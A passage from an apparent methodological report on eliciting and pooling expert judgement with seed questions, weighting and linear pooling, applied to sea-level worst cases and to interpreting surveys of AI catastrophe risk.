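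Analysts can also vary the weights between questions by using each expert's information score for each question. Experts who know little about a question can then reduce their own influence by giving a wider range. This works only if they recognise when they know little, which overprecise experts may not.

### How many seed questions are enough

Cooke originally recommended eight to ten seed questions. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 for a workshop that lasts at least a day and has no more than 35 target questions, though they say this comes from experience rather than proper studies. Cooke acknowledges that ten questions reveal only large differences between experts, but he considers this a fair compromise because the differences within real panels are usually large and long questionnaires tire people out.

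Ten questions are especially weak evidence about the upper end of an expert's ranges, the end that matters most for a worst-case estimate. Suppose the truth exceeds the expert's 95th percentiles 15% of the time, three times as often as it should. The chance that none of the answers exceeds them is still about 20% with ten questions, but below 1% with 30.

Adding questions helps less if the same events affect many of the answers, and the calibration score doesn't account for this. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, simulated perfectly calibrated experts. About 5% of them scored below 0.05 on 30 independent questions, as they should, but 26% did on 30 fairly strongly related questions.

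Calleo's correction replaces the number of questions in the formula with the number of independent questions that would carry the same information, which was about 14 for the 30 related questions. The table shows how often simulated experts whose ranges were too narrow scored below 0.05 with this correction. The coverage figures assume that errors follow a bell curve.

| Width of the expert's intervals | Coverage of 90% intervals | Caught with 30 independent questions | Caught with 30 related questions |
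|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90% | 4% | 5% |
| 80% of correct | 81% | 23% | 13% |
| 65% of correct | 71% | 65% | 34% |
| 50% of correct | 59% | 96% | 73% |

Even a test of 30 questions will often fail to show that an expert's ranges are moderately too narrow. In three studies of political violence, terrorism and oil markets, Calleo estimated that 18 to 21 questions with known answers carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. Other reasonable assumptions about how the questions are related gave results from 8 to 15.

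The correction can greatly change an individual expert's weight. If the ten questions in the two-expert example counted as only five, expert B's calibration score would rise from 0.0018 to 0.057, and their share of the weight from under 0.5% to about 11%. But Calleo found that correcting the scores didn't improve the weighted forecasts in simulations, and sometimes made them slightly worse. Most of the experts whom the uncorrected scores penalised too heavily were in fact miscalibrated.

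### What makes a good seed question

A seed question should require the same kind of judgement as the target questions, so general-knowledge questions are unsuitable. Colson and Cooke cite a 1988 study in which experts did no better than non-experts on almanac questions, such as the population of Venice, and the experts' results on those questions didn't predict how well they did in their own field.

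Hanea and Nane prefer questions about the target subject whose answers will come out shortly after the elicitation, such as vaccination rates that the World Health Organization will publish a month later. Experts can't look up the answers and may not realise which questions will be used to score them. If the answers already exist, Hanea and Nane recommend having a facilitator present while the experts respond.

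Questions about a neighbouring subject are less desirable but sometimes unavoidable. In a study of a parasite newly found in one species of oyster, analysts had to ask about other combinations of parasite and oyster. Hanea and Nane say researchers still don't know how well experts can extend their knowledge to a neighbouring subject.

Seed questions, the ones with known answers, should also have the same format as the questions about AI catastrophe. Hanea and Nane cite studies in which experts who were better at giving percentiles tended to be worse at judging how strongly two quantities were related. They recommend varied questions that make experts combine several sources of uncertainty rather than recall a fact. Specialists who check the draft questions can't join the panel, because they have already seen them.

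### Seed questions for AI

AI is in some ways a good subject for seed questions, since new results come out constantly. Three kinds seem practical:

| Kind of question | Example | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upcoming benchmark scores | What share of tasks on a new hacking benchmark will a company's next model complete? | Answers arrive within weeks or months | One strong model can raise many scores at once |
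| Unpublished trial results | In a finished trial, what share of novices using AI completed a laboratory task? | Tests what people can do with AI | Few suitable trials exist |
| Incident counts and losses | What losses from cyber-enabled crime will the FBI report for 2026? | Measures real harm | The total depends on what victims report |

Benchmark scores are the easiest to collect, but a panel scored only on them could have answered far fewer independent questions than it seems. If the errors on every pair of questions had a correlation of at least 0.5, Calleo's formula implies that even an unlimited number of questions would provide no more information than about seven independent ones. Using all three kinds of question and choosing benchmarks that measure different skills should help. The analyst should also record which model, period and type of harm each question concerns, so that someone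 can later estimate how much the answers overlap.

Some experts may also already know the answers. An employee of an AI company may have seen a model's scores before their release, and this inside information would make them look well calibrated. The analyst could ask that expert about other companies' models or leave their answer out. Trial results are easier to protect if the researchers who ran the trial keep them secret until the panel has answered.

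The method doesn't suit some figures. If a benchmark is nearly solved, an expert may want to give 100% as the 95th percentile, but that leaves no room for the 5% chance of a higher score. Small counts have the same problem at the low end. If an expert's median for the number of billion-dollar AI-enabled attacks next year is one, the only lower number is zero, but a 5th percentile of zero implies a 5% chance of fewer than zero attacks. Incident questions therefore work best with large counts or total losses, even though the rare attacks would be closer to what the client wants to know.

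*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) used benchmark scores as known-answer questions, although its experts were language models playing different roles. For two hacking benchmarks, Lorenz and Fritz hid one AI agent's success rate and asked the panel to estimate it from the other agents' results. For a third, they hid the agent's result on one type of task. The panel's ranges contained the hidden figure in 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. The panel had been asked for plausible ranges, not 90% intervals, so these figures don't measure coverage in the usual sense. But analysts could ask human experts the same kind of question, using scores that nobody has published yet.

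### Whether the skill carries over to catastrophes

The most serious objection to seed questions is that people who answer them well may not be good at judging unprecedented catastrophes. Researchers have rarely been able to check this. Colson and Cooke report that researchers later observed the target quantities in only two of 45 older studies using the method, and in none of 33 newer ones. Researchers usually test the weights on held-back seed questions instead, which shows whether skill carries over from some seed questions to others, but not whether it carries over to the targets.

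The almanac study gives reason to take the objection seriously. Cooke and his colleagues sensibly use it to argue for testing experts on questions from their own field. But if skill at giving ranges doesn't carry over from general knowledge to an expert's field, it may also fail to carry over from questions about next month's benchmark scores to questions about an engineered pandemic. In XPT, accuracy on short-term questions was almost uncorrelated with views on long-term risk.

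Most seed questions also concern outcomes close to what experts have already seen. An expert can do well on them by extending a trend and allowing for its usual variation. In a catastrophe, the trend may break or something may happen that nobody considered. On one of Lorenz and Fritz's benchmarks, the panels' estimates were furthest off when the hidden agent was better than every agent the panels had been shown. A global disaster would be much further from today's incidents than that agent's result was from the known results.

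The method is designed for questions about quantities, so it also doesn't directly apply to questions about the probability of an event, such as human extinction by 2100. Hanea and Nane say that scoring probabilities requires a different formula and many more seed questions, and they advise against mixing the two kinds of question. An expert's score on benchmark percentiles is therefore not a proper basis for weighting that expert's probability of extinction.

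Breaking a catastrophe into parts can make what experts estimate more like the seed questions. Experts may never get feedback on estimates of a trillion-dollar cyberattack, but they can get it on how often attackers succeed, how quickly companies patch software and how much ordinary attacks cost. Seed scores are more credible for weighting experts' estimates of those quantities than their estimates of the total. Someone still has to judge how the parts would combine in an extreme case, and the seed questions don't test that judgment.

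A bad score is also more useful than a good one. If an expert's ranges for next year's losses miss half the time, there is little reason to trust their range for losses a thousand times larger. Accurate ranges for next year's losses are weaker evidence, because the larger losses are harder to estimate. Lorenz and Fritz similarly treat their language models' accuracy on questions with known answers as necessary for reliability, but not as proof that the models' other estimates are right.

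## How to combine several experts' ranges

After weighting the experts, an analyst must still choose what to average, and that choice can matter more than the weights. Suppose one expert's 90% interval runs from 0 to 1 and another's from 10 to 11. Quantile averaging takes the mean of the two 5th percentiles and the mean of the two 95th percentiles, which gives an interval of 5 to 6. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) uses this example to warn against the method. The combined interval is as narrow as either expert's, and it covers values that both experts consider very unlikely.

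The linear pool averages the experts' probabilities. For each possible value, the analyst averages the chances the experts give of the truth being lower. If both experts spread their probability evenly inside their intervals, the pool's 90% interval runs from about 0.06 to 10.94. At most about 5% of the probability lies between 1 and 10, though, so reporting only the two ends would mislead readers, who also need to know that the panel has split into two camps.

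### What happens to a lone pessimist

Quantile averaging makes the combined interval exactly as wide as the average expert's, however far apart the experts are. In the linear pool, disagreement adds width. With equal weights, the spread of the pool follows a simple rule:

variance of the pool = average of the experts' variances + variance of the experts' means

The two experts above have means of 0.5 and 10.5, so the last term is 25. That term alone gives the pool a standard deviation of about 5, which is many times the standard deviation of either expert.

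The rule doesn't mean that the linear pool always has the higher 95th percentile. Suppose most of a panel expects losses from some kind of attack to be between $10 billion and $40 billion, with a median of $20 billion. One pessimist gives a 90% interval of $40 billion to $1 trillion, with a median of $200 billion. If everyone's uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the combined 95th percentile depends heavily on the size of the panel:

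| Panel | 95th percentile, linear pool | 95th percentile, quantile averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimist and one other | $701 billion | $520 billion |
| Pessimist and nine others | $200 billion | $136 billion |
| Pessimist and 19 others | $58 billion | $88 billion |

In a panel of 20, the pessimist has only 5% of the total weight, so nearly all of that expert's distribution fits above the pool's 95th percentile. That percentile, which many readers take for the worst case, therefore barely reflects the pessimist's view. The pool still gives losses above $1 trillion a chance of one in 400, which is the pessimist's 5% probability divided by 20. Quantile averaging gives them a chance of about one in 400,000. An analyst who uses a linear pool for a worst-case estimate should therefore report the chance of passing the thresholds that matter, as well as the 95th percentile.

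### How the two methods have done on known answers

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, report a test by Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke of quantile averaging in 33 studies that used Cooke's scoring method. The averaged percentiles got a calibration score below 5% in 18 studies, and below 0.1% in nine. The best-calibrated expert on each panel scored below 5% in only seven studies and never below 0.1%. The comparison is unfair to averaging because the best expert was picked after scoring, but a score below 5% in 18 of 33 studies is a bad result on its own.

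The Great Barrier Reef study allows a more direct comparison, because eight groups answered the same 13 questions. In *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, Hemming, Hanea and colleagues rescaled the participants' final ranges to 90% intervals and combined them by quantile averaging and by linear pooling. With quantile averaging, the median group's interval contained the truth 77% of the time, compared with 85% for the linear pool. These figures became 76% and 90% after the researchers corrected for two questions where the true answer was zero, which their software had counted as misses. The linear pool's intervals were also wider. Its typical interval covered 42% of the range of answers that anyone had given, compared with about 25% for the quantile average.

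Averaging can also distort the best guess. In a study for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true figure was 200. A few very high guesses pulled the average of the experts' medians up to 533, while the median of the linear pool was close to 200. Across 570 such questions, Cooke and colleagues found that the averaged medians were typically 1.46 times as far from the truth as the median of an equally weighted linear pool. They call this a 46% improvement, but the linear pool reduced the error by about 32%.

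Economic forecasts give the opposite result. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler, 2013) tested both methods on growth and inflation forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Quantile averaging did better, whether the linear pool was overconfident or underconfident. The paper also proved that the two methods always give the same mean and that quantile averaging always gives the lower variance.

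Both findings can be right, because the better method depends on how good the experts are and how correlated their errors are. The table shows a simplified case with two equally good experts whose errors follow a bell curve.

| Experts' own 90% intervals | Errors | Coverage of each expert | Coverage, quantile averaging | Coverage, linear pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct width | Independent | 90% | 98% | 99% |
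| Half the correct width | Independent | 59% | 76% | 88% |
| Half the correct width | Identical | 59% | 59% | 59% |

The extra width is unnecessary when two well-calibrated experts have independent information, because averaging already cancels some of their errors. When both experts are overprecise, the linear pool adds nearly all the extra width they need, without anyone having to decide how overprecise they are. But it does so only because the experts disagree. If they rely on the same sources and make the same mistake, neither method helps. This is a serious concern for AI panels, whose members often read the same papers and test the same models.

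The linear pool is the safer default for a worst-case estimate because most experts in the studies with known answers gave ranges that were too narrow or badly centred. Quantile averaging is easier to justify when an analyst has evidence that the experts' ranges are about right.

### Equal and performance weighting in 49 studies

Cooke and colleagues compared equal and performance weighting on seed questions they had held back. In a study with ten seed questions, they used eight to set the experts' weights, then scored the weighted pool and an equally weighted pool on the other two. They averaged the results over all 45 ways to choose the eight. They repeated this in 49 studies, setting the weights with about 80% of the seed questions each time. Both pools were linear, so only the weights differed.

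Performance weighting had the higher combined score, the product of the calibration and information scores, in 42 of the 49 studies. If the weights made no difference, the chance of a result at least that good would be about 1 in 5.5 million. Across all the studies, the combined score was 1.63 times as high with performance weighting (geometric mean). Much of the gain came from panels with an outstanding member. The typical ratio was 2.1 when the best expert's calibration score was above 0.5 and 1.2 when it was lower.

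Performance weighting had the higher combined score on the held-back questions because its distributions were narrower, but it was less well calibrated. Its average calibration score was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weighting. In the earlier analysis of 33 studies, Colson and Cooke found that performance weighting had about twice the information score of equal weighting and about three-quarters of the calibration score. Doubling the information score corresponds roughly to halving the width of the 90% interval.

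Calibration scores are hard to interpret, but for studies with two held-back questions they can be roughly converted into coverage. If the medians are unbiased and the misses fall evenly on both sides, a pool whose 90% intervals contain the truth 90% of the time would average 0.56. An average of 0.54 would mean coverage of about 88%, and 0.43 about 74%. The true difference in coverage may well be smaller, because many of the studies had more than two held-back questions and biased medians also lower the score. A score of 0.43 is still far better than most individual experts achieve.

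Most of the improvement in coverage over a typical expert comes from pooling whole distributions. Performance weighting then makes the result more precise but somewhat less well calibrated. Whether that is a good trade depends on the purpose. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) describes the general goal of forecasting as finding the sharpest distributions that are still calibrated.

By that standard, a narrower range can't make up for worse calibration, but the combined score allows it to. An analyst who needs a best guess with a usefully narrow range may welcome that tradeoff, but someone who needs a reliable 95th percentile has less reason to accept it.

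### The dispute over weighting

Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, had already questioned whether performance weighting still helps on questions that the analyst didn't use to set the weights. In each of 14 studies, he removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in nine of the 14, and luck alone would produce a result at least that good about 21% of the time.

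Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, replied that this test is biased against weighting, because removing a question that an expert got badly wrong raises that expert's weight just when the pool has to answer that question. Cooke split the seed questions in 13 studies into halves and used each half to predict the other. Performance weighting won 20 of the 26 comparisons. He put the probability of this happening by chance at 0.12%, but that is the probability of 21 or more wins, and for 20 or more it is 0.47%. The result still favours weighting, though the 26 comparisons aren't independent because the two halves of a study share the same experts.

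Cooke's figures also show that equal weighting is not always better calibrated. Performance weighting had a higher calibration score in 13 of the 26 comparisons, a lower one in seven, and the same one in six. The equally weighted pool scored below 5% in nine comparisons, and the performance-weighted pool did so in five. Each half had at least eight questions, so most tests in the newer analysis were shorter, but Cooke's studies were older and less uniform. Equal weighting can fail badly when most of a panel is wrong in the same direction.

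Bolger and Rowe doubt that seed questions measure expertise well enough to justify unequal weights. Cooke answered in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015) that they had ignored the large public record of how experts performed. Bolger and Rowe replied in *There is Data, and then there is Data* (2015) that only experiments could settle the matter. They have a point, because held-back seed questions usually resemble the ones that set the weights. A better test would score experts on one set of questions, then check whether the resulting weights still help as new questions become harder and less familiar.

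Another objection, which Cooke and colleagues attribute to Wilson and to Winkler and colleagues, is that differences between experts' scores may be mostly noise. An expert might score badly because of tiredness or an unlucky choice of questions. Cooke and colleagues replied with their test of shuffled panels, which showed that noise couldn't explain all the differences, though they estimate that it may explain all of them in about a fifth of the studies. The evidence was stronger for the worst experts than for the best, because shuffling reproduced the very low scores less well than the very high ones.

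The shuffling test shows that experts differ in skill, but it doesn't refute equal weighting. Cooke and colleagues argue that it does, because shuffling the answers doesn't change an equally weighted pool. Suppose one expert's typical error is 10 and another's is 12, and the errors are independent. The average of their best guesses has a typical error of 7.8, so an analyst who correctly identified the better expert and ignored the other would do worse than one who averaged the two. Even when experts differ in skill, the weights an analyst estimates from ten questions can be too crude to beat a plain average. Only tests on held-back questions show whether weighting by skill improves on that average.

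Weighting also takes time and money. Hanea, McBride and colleagues note in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* that both are often scarce when policy makers turn to experts. In the reef study, Hemming and colleagues struggled to find questions whose answers would be known within three to six months, even though scientists monitor the reef closely. They also found the scoring software difficult to use. The performance-weighted intervals contained the truth about as often as the equally weighted ones and were narrower by about 10% of the full range of answers. Even this modest gain may be overstated, because the researchers set the weights and tested them on the same 13 questions. With weighting, some groups' best guesses also became worse than those of their median member.

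Hemming and colleagues conclude that the expense is justified when the stakes are high, as in the Great Lakes, where fisheries are valuable and bad management could lead to lawsuits. Estimates of AI catastrophe easily meet that condition. Seed questions are useful even if the analyst weights the experts equally, because the answers show whether the equally weighted pool is calibrated and can identify experts whose ranges are too poor to include. For a worst-case estimate, it seems sensible to start with an equally weighted linear pool and publish the performance-weighted result beside it. If the two 95th percentiles are far apart, readers should know which experts account for the difference.

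### Correcting each expert's range

Performance weighting reduces the influence of an overprecise expert but leaves that expert's range as narrow as before. An analyst can instead use past misses to widen the range. The model that Clemen and Lichtendahl applied to forecasts of space debris does this with three multipliers, β, α₁ and α₂:

- corrected median = β × median
- corrected 5th percentile = corrected median − α₁ × (median − 5th percentile)
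- corrected 95th percentile = corrected median + α₂ × (95th percentile − median)

Clemen and Lichtendahl's fuller version covers all seven experts in the debris study. It treats their multipliers as draws from a common population, so each expert's record helps estimate the others' multipliers. It can therefore also correct the ranges of a newcomer from the same field who has answered no seed questions. They estimated that the newcomer's typical multipliers would be 0.79 for the median, 1.83 for the lower distance and 5.07 for the upper one. They put the chance that the newcomer's upper distance would already be wide enough at only 6%.

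They then imagined a newcomer who gives 400, 450 and 500:

| | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer's forecast | 400 | 450 | 500 |
| Using the typical multipliers only | 264 | 356 | 609 |
| Clemen and Lichtendahl's full correction | 38 | 417 | 1,202 |

The full correction gives a much wider range because nobody knows the newcomer's multipliers. They might be typical, or the newcomer might be as overprecise as the worst of the seven. Multiplying every range by the average correction would ignore this uncertainty and put the 95th percentile only about half as high.

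*A Bayesian method for calibration and aggregation of expert judgement* (Hartley and French, 2020) argues that three percentiles per question are too few to estimate three multipliers, so the estimates depend almost entirely on the analyst's starting assumptions. Their version leaves the median alone and corrects only its distances to the other two percentiles. The method also assumes that an expert errs in the same way on every question, which is doubtful if the seed questions concern ordinary losses and the target is a catastrophe.

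Hartley and French tried their version on a study of child health insurance in Arkansas, in which four experts had answered ten seed questions. The truth fell outside the experts' 90% intervals 58% of the time, with individual miss rates from 30% to 80%. One target question asked how many adolescents would have regular check-ups in 2020 if two programmes supporting children's health coverage ended. Three experts gave medians of about 20, and the fourth, who had missed on 80% of the seed questions, was nearly certain the figure would exceed 30.

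| Method | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weighting | 10.4 | 20.8 | 36.4 |
| Performance weighting | 10.0 | 19.1 | 26.0 |
| Widening each range, then combining | 7.8 | 23.8 | 41.6 |

With performance weighting, the fourth expert's view almost disappears from the upper end. Widening keeps that view but treats it as much less certain, so it overlaps with the other three. Hartley and French don't claim their result is more accurate, and they had no true answers to the target questions to check it against.

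An analyst who widens experts' ranges before pooling them can easily correct for overprecision twice. In the earlier example of two overprecise experts with independent errors, the linear pool alone raised coverage from 59% to 88%. Had the analyst first doubled the width of both intervals, the pool would have contained the truth 99% of the time, and its upper end would have been needlessly high. It is safer to pool the ranges first, test the pool on seed questions, and widen it only if it misses the truth too often. Ranjan and Gneiting, in *Combining probability forecasts*, likewise adjust the pool after averaging yes/no forecasts.

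### Ice sheets and the worst case for sea level

The best-known worst-case estimates from Cooke's method concern the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica. Ice models can't yet reliably predict how fast the sheets might collapse, so Jonathan Bamber, Willy Aspinall and colleagues asked experts instead. An early panel had 10 members and 11 seed questions, and one in 2018 had 20 members and 16 seed questions. According to Cooke and colleagues, agreeing on the best seed questions for the later panel took longer than coming up with them.

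Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues published the later panel's results in 2019. For 5°C of warming, the pooled median for the ice sheets' contribution to sea level by 2100 was 51 centimetres, and the 95th percentile was 178 centimetres. Adding the expansion of warmer seawater and the melting of smaller glaciers took the 95th percentile for total sea-level rise above two metres. That was more than twice the upper figure of 98 centimetres that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had given in 2013 for its highest-emissions scenario.

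Some of the gap between those two upper figures comes from comparing the top of a "likely" range with a 95th percentile. The climate panel uses "likely" to mean a chance of at least two in three, so it had left room for sea levels above 98 centimetres. The experts had also become less certain since 2013, mainly about how the ice moves. The researchers allowed for several ice sheets losing ice quickly at the same time, which makes very large totals more likely. Adding up separate estimates as if they were unrelated would have missed this.

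The weights behind such a result can change sharply with the choice of seed questions. Cooke and colleagues calculated weights for the 2018 panel using each of the 560 possible sets of 13 questions from its 16 seed questions. Twelve of the 20 experts never received any weight. Of the other eight, seven each received all the weight for some sets and none for others. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that their tests support performance weighting as a method but can't validate a particular set of weights. A planner deciding how high to build a sea wall should therefore also look at the equally weighted 95th percentile, to see how much the estimate depends on three or four seed questions.

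## How to read surveys of AI risk

The methods described so far work best for quantities, such as losses or sea level, but most published figures on AI catastrophe are probabilities of a yes/no event. Surveys also differ in their questions, their respondents and their methods of combining answers. Two published figures can therefore be far apart even if the experts surveyed agree.

### What each survey counts as a catastrophe

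The table compares three surveys: the ninth wave of LEAP, the Delphi study of 272 experts that MIT publishes, and AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. AI Impacts, a research group, also ran a survey in 2024 but has not published the results.

| | LEAP, wave 9 | MIT Delphi study | AI Impacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | May to June 2026 | September to November 2025 | October 2023 |
| What counts | More than 10% of people die within a five-year period | More than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation | Human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" |
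| Deadline | 2030, 2050 or 2100 | Five years | None in two versions, 100 years in a third |
| Assumption | Slow or rapid AI progress | No new AI-specific safeguards, or cost-effective ones | None |
| Type of average | Median | Mean | Both |
| Main result | Rapid progress: 1%, 5%, 10%. Slow progress: 0.08%, 1%, 2% | At least 10% for 18 of 24 risks, without new safeguards | Medians of 5%, 10% and 5% for three wordings |

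LEAP's median expert gives a 1% chance of catastrophe by 2030, even with rapid progress, while the Delphi panel gives 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities alone over nearly the same period. These estimates don't contradict each other, because the surveys use different thresholds. LEAP counts only catastrophes that cause roughly 800 million deaths or more. A risk can reach the Delphi study's threshold without killing anyone, for example through "authoritarian lock-in".

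Another LEAP question makes the two surveys easier to compare. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The experts thought that such an event, if it happens, has a one-in-four chance of coming by 2031. Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 15% chance by 2031, which is within the range of 12.8% to 21.5% that the Delphi panel gave for its five most severe risks. The comparison is rough, because the LEAP event needs only 50 deaths and the product of two medians may not match any expert's view. But much of the gap between the surveys seems to come from differences in which events they count.

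LEAP's 10% for 2100 also assumes rapid progress, in which AI can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. To get an overall figure, a reader needs to know how likely that is. In February 2026, LEAP's median expert gave rapid progress a 20% chance and slow progress about 24% (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*). If the risk under moderate progress is between the risks under slow and rapid progress, the overall figure for 2100 is between about 4% and 8%. The scenario probabilities need checking too. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* noticed that an early scenario question had asked people to predict other people's judgements, and the institute corrected its report.

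The Delphi study's "18 of 24" depends heavily on where the researchers set the threshold. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* calls 10% a "descriptive reference level" and warns that small changes to the severity scale could move a risk across it. False information, for example, got 12.8%, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.9% to 18.1%. That interval shows how much the panel's average might vary with a different sample of experts, not how unsure each expert was. Yet MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* tells the public that under most risk frameworks, a 10% chance over five years would be "intolerable" and require action.

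The 18 figures don't give the chance of at least one catastrophe. If each risk had a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one would be 85%. If the same few events would cause all of them, it could be as low as the largest single figure, 21.5%. The researchers didn't ask about this combined chance, and they expect the outcomes to be correlated.

What counts as damage is also unclear. PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* quotes a panellist who called the question "severely flawed". The panellist argued that if 200 graphic designers who each earned $50,000 lose a year's work to AI, the damage already exceeds $1 million, even if everyone else benefits. By the same reckoning, two million such workers losing a year's work would be a $100 billion catastrophe. An expert who subtracts the benefits would give a much lower probability of catastrophe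 than one who doesn't.

Experts can also disagree about what AI has caused. When Slattery (2026) announced the Delphi study in *Prioritizing Risks from AI*, a reader asked how much the figures would change if they covered every source of risk. The reader suggested that if they changed little, AI might just have become associated with existing risks. The Delphi study can't answer this, but LEAP has estimates for both. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 10% chance of one related to AI. Some experts who attributed most of the risk to AI argued that it is becoming so entangled with every other danger that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Their figures therefore include disasters that other experts would blame on war or disease.

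### Small changes in wording, large changes in the answer

AI Impacts randomly gave each respondent one of three questions about extinction or similar disempowerment. The median answer was 5% for the question about "future AI advances" in general and 10% for the question only about humans failing to control advanced AI. But failing to control AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from that cause can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. The means differed less, at 16.2% and 19.4%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move a median from 5% to 10%.

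Wording has an even larger effect on dates. Some respondents were asked when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and they gave a 50% chance by 2047. Others were asked about every occupation instead of every task, and they gave a 50% chance only by 2116. The dates also depend on how the analyst fits a curve to each person's answers and then combines the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgement.

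Reports often shorten the AI Impacts result to "a 5% chance of extinction". In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader says it's unclear how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction, and suspects the share is low because some respondents wrote about other outcomes.

Who answers a survey matters as much as how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer between 40% and 60% to almost the same question, but from people who had chosen to attend a public talk on the subject at Harvard. The AI Impacts sample could have a similar bias, since only 15% of the researchers contacted took part. But the invitation didn't mention risk, and respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%. This is good evidence that worried researchers didn't produce the result.

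The Delphi study is more exposed to this problem because some of its experts nominated themselves, and the experts rated only the risks they knew about. As few as 34 people rated some risks. Specialists don't always give their own subject the highest ratings, though. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth when all the experts named their top concerns, but only 20th when those who knew the subject rated its severity.

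### Disagreement between experts and each expert's own uncertainty

News reports often present the disagreement between experts as the uncertainty about the risk, which leaves out each expert's own uncertainty.

Karger and colleagues measured experts' own uncertainty separately from the disagreement between experts. They asked economists and AI experts for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of quantities such as economic growth, both overall and assuming rapid AI progress. They then pooled the experts' distributions and divided the pooled variance into four parts. Two parts come from each expert's own uncertainty about which AI scenario will happen and about the outcome within a scenario. The other two come from disagreement between experts about the same two questions.

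| Forecast | Own uncertainty, outcome | Own uncertainty, scenario | Disagreement, outcome | Disagreement, scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic growth, 2030 | 79% | 5% | 16% | 0.4% |
| Economic growth, 2050 | 69% | 4% | 26% | 0.3% |
| Share of adults in the labour force, 2050 | 45% | 3% | 52% | 0.4% |
| Share of wealth held by the richest tenth, 2050 | 79% | 2% | 19% | 0.2% |

For growth in 2030, about 84% of the variance came from experts' own uncertainty. Their central estimates alone had a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for the pooled forecasts. For the labour force in 2050, disagreement between experts accounted for slightly more than half of the variance, so no fixed rule converts the spread of central estimates into the total spread.

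The last column shows that disagreement about the pace of AI accounted for less than 1% of the variance in these forecasts. Experts mostly disagreed about what would happen to the economy at a given level of AI. This contradicts the economist Cunningham's 2025 argument that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. A survey of catastrophic risk could use the same method to learn whether experts disagree about how capable AI will become or about how dangerous capable AI would be.

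The results depend on fitting bell curves to the experts' percentiles. Karger and colleagues dropped some forecasts, including 22% of those from AI experts about growth in 2030, and used the experts' ranges without adjusting them. If those ranges should all have been twice as wide, the standard deviation for growth in 2030 would be about 2.8 points instead of 1.5, and almost all of the increase would come from the experts' own uncertainty.

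Close agreement can also be misleading. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question. The median answer was 10%, and 90% of the answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower spread than among human experts. But language models learn from much of the same text, so their answers are far from 241 independent judgements. When the models reasoned for longer, their estimates barely changed, but their uncertainty ranges widened, mostly towards higher risk.

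### What overconfidence means for a 1% estimate

Experts who are overconfident about yes/no events give probabilities too close to 0 or 1, so correcting for overconfidence would raise a 1% estimate. Underconfident experts stay too close to 50%, so correcting for underconfidence would lower it. Researchers know little about which correction experts on AI catastrophe need, because very low probabilities are hard to check.

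With XPT's 38 resolved questions, luck would largely decide whether a forecaster who gives 1% to each of many rare events looks better than one who gives 0.1%. Suppose they are scored by the rule of *Crystal Ball Cup*, a forecasting contest, which takes the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened and adds a constant. Each time an event doesn't happen, the second forecaster gains 0.009 points on the first. The first time one does happen, the second forecaster loses 2.3 points to the first, about as much as they would gain from 250 events that don't happen.

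People may also be bad at expressing small chances. AI Impacts discusses an experiment by the organisers of XPT in which respondents first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave their answers as "1 in X" instead of a percentage. Their estimates of extinction risk were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those of people asked in the usual way. A drop of six orders of magnitude would turn 5% into 1 in 20 million.

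AI Impacts doubts that this effect explains its own results. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a million but feels obliged to give a whole number would probably write 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents gave 10% or more, and they probably didn't all mean a tiny chance. People who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave similar or slightly higher numbers than those who hadn't. AI Impacts also knows of only one study that found the effect.

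These are good reasons not to divide every survey result by a million. The experiment also changed two things, so it doesn't show whether the odds format or the examples lowered the answers. People who have just read the odds of a lightning strike may anchor on them, as people asked for a percentage may anchor on whole numbers. Neither format has been shown to be accurate for extinction. LEAP's median of 0.08% by 2030 with slow progress shows that many experts will give answers below 1% when they think the risk is that low. A survey could test the format alone by asking half its respondents for percentages and half for odds, without examples, and publishing both results.

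### One number from ten experts

Suppose seven experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 1%, two at 10% and one at 50%. The median is 1% and the mean is 7.7%. LEAP reports medians and the Delphi study reports means, so the same ten estimates would produce a figure nearly eight times as high in the Delphi study.

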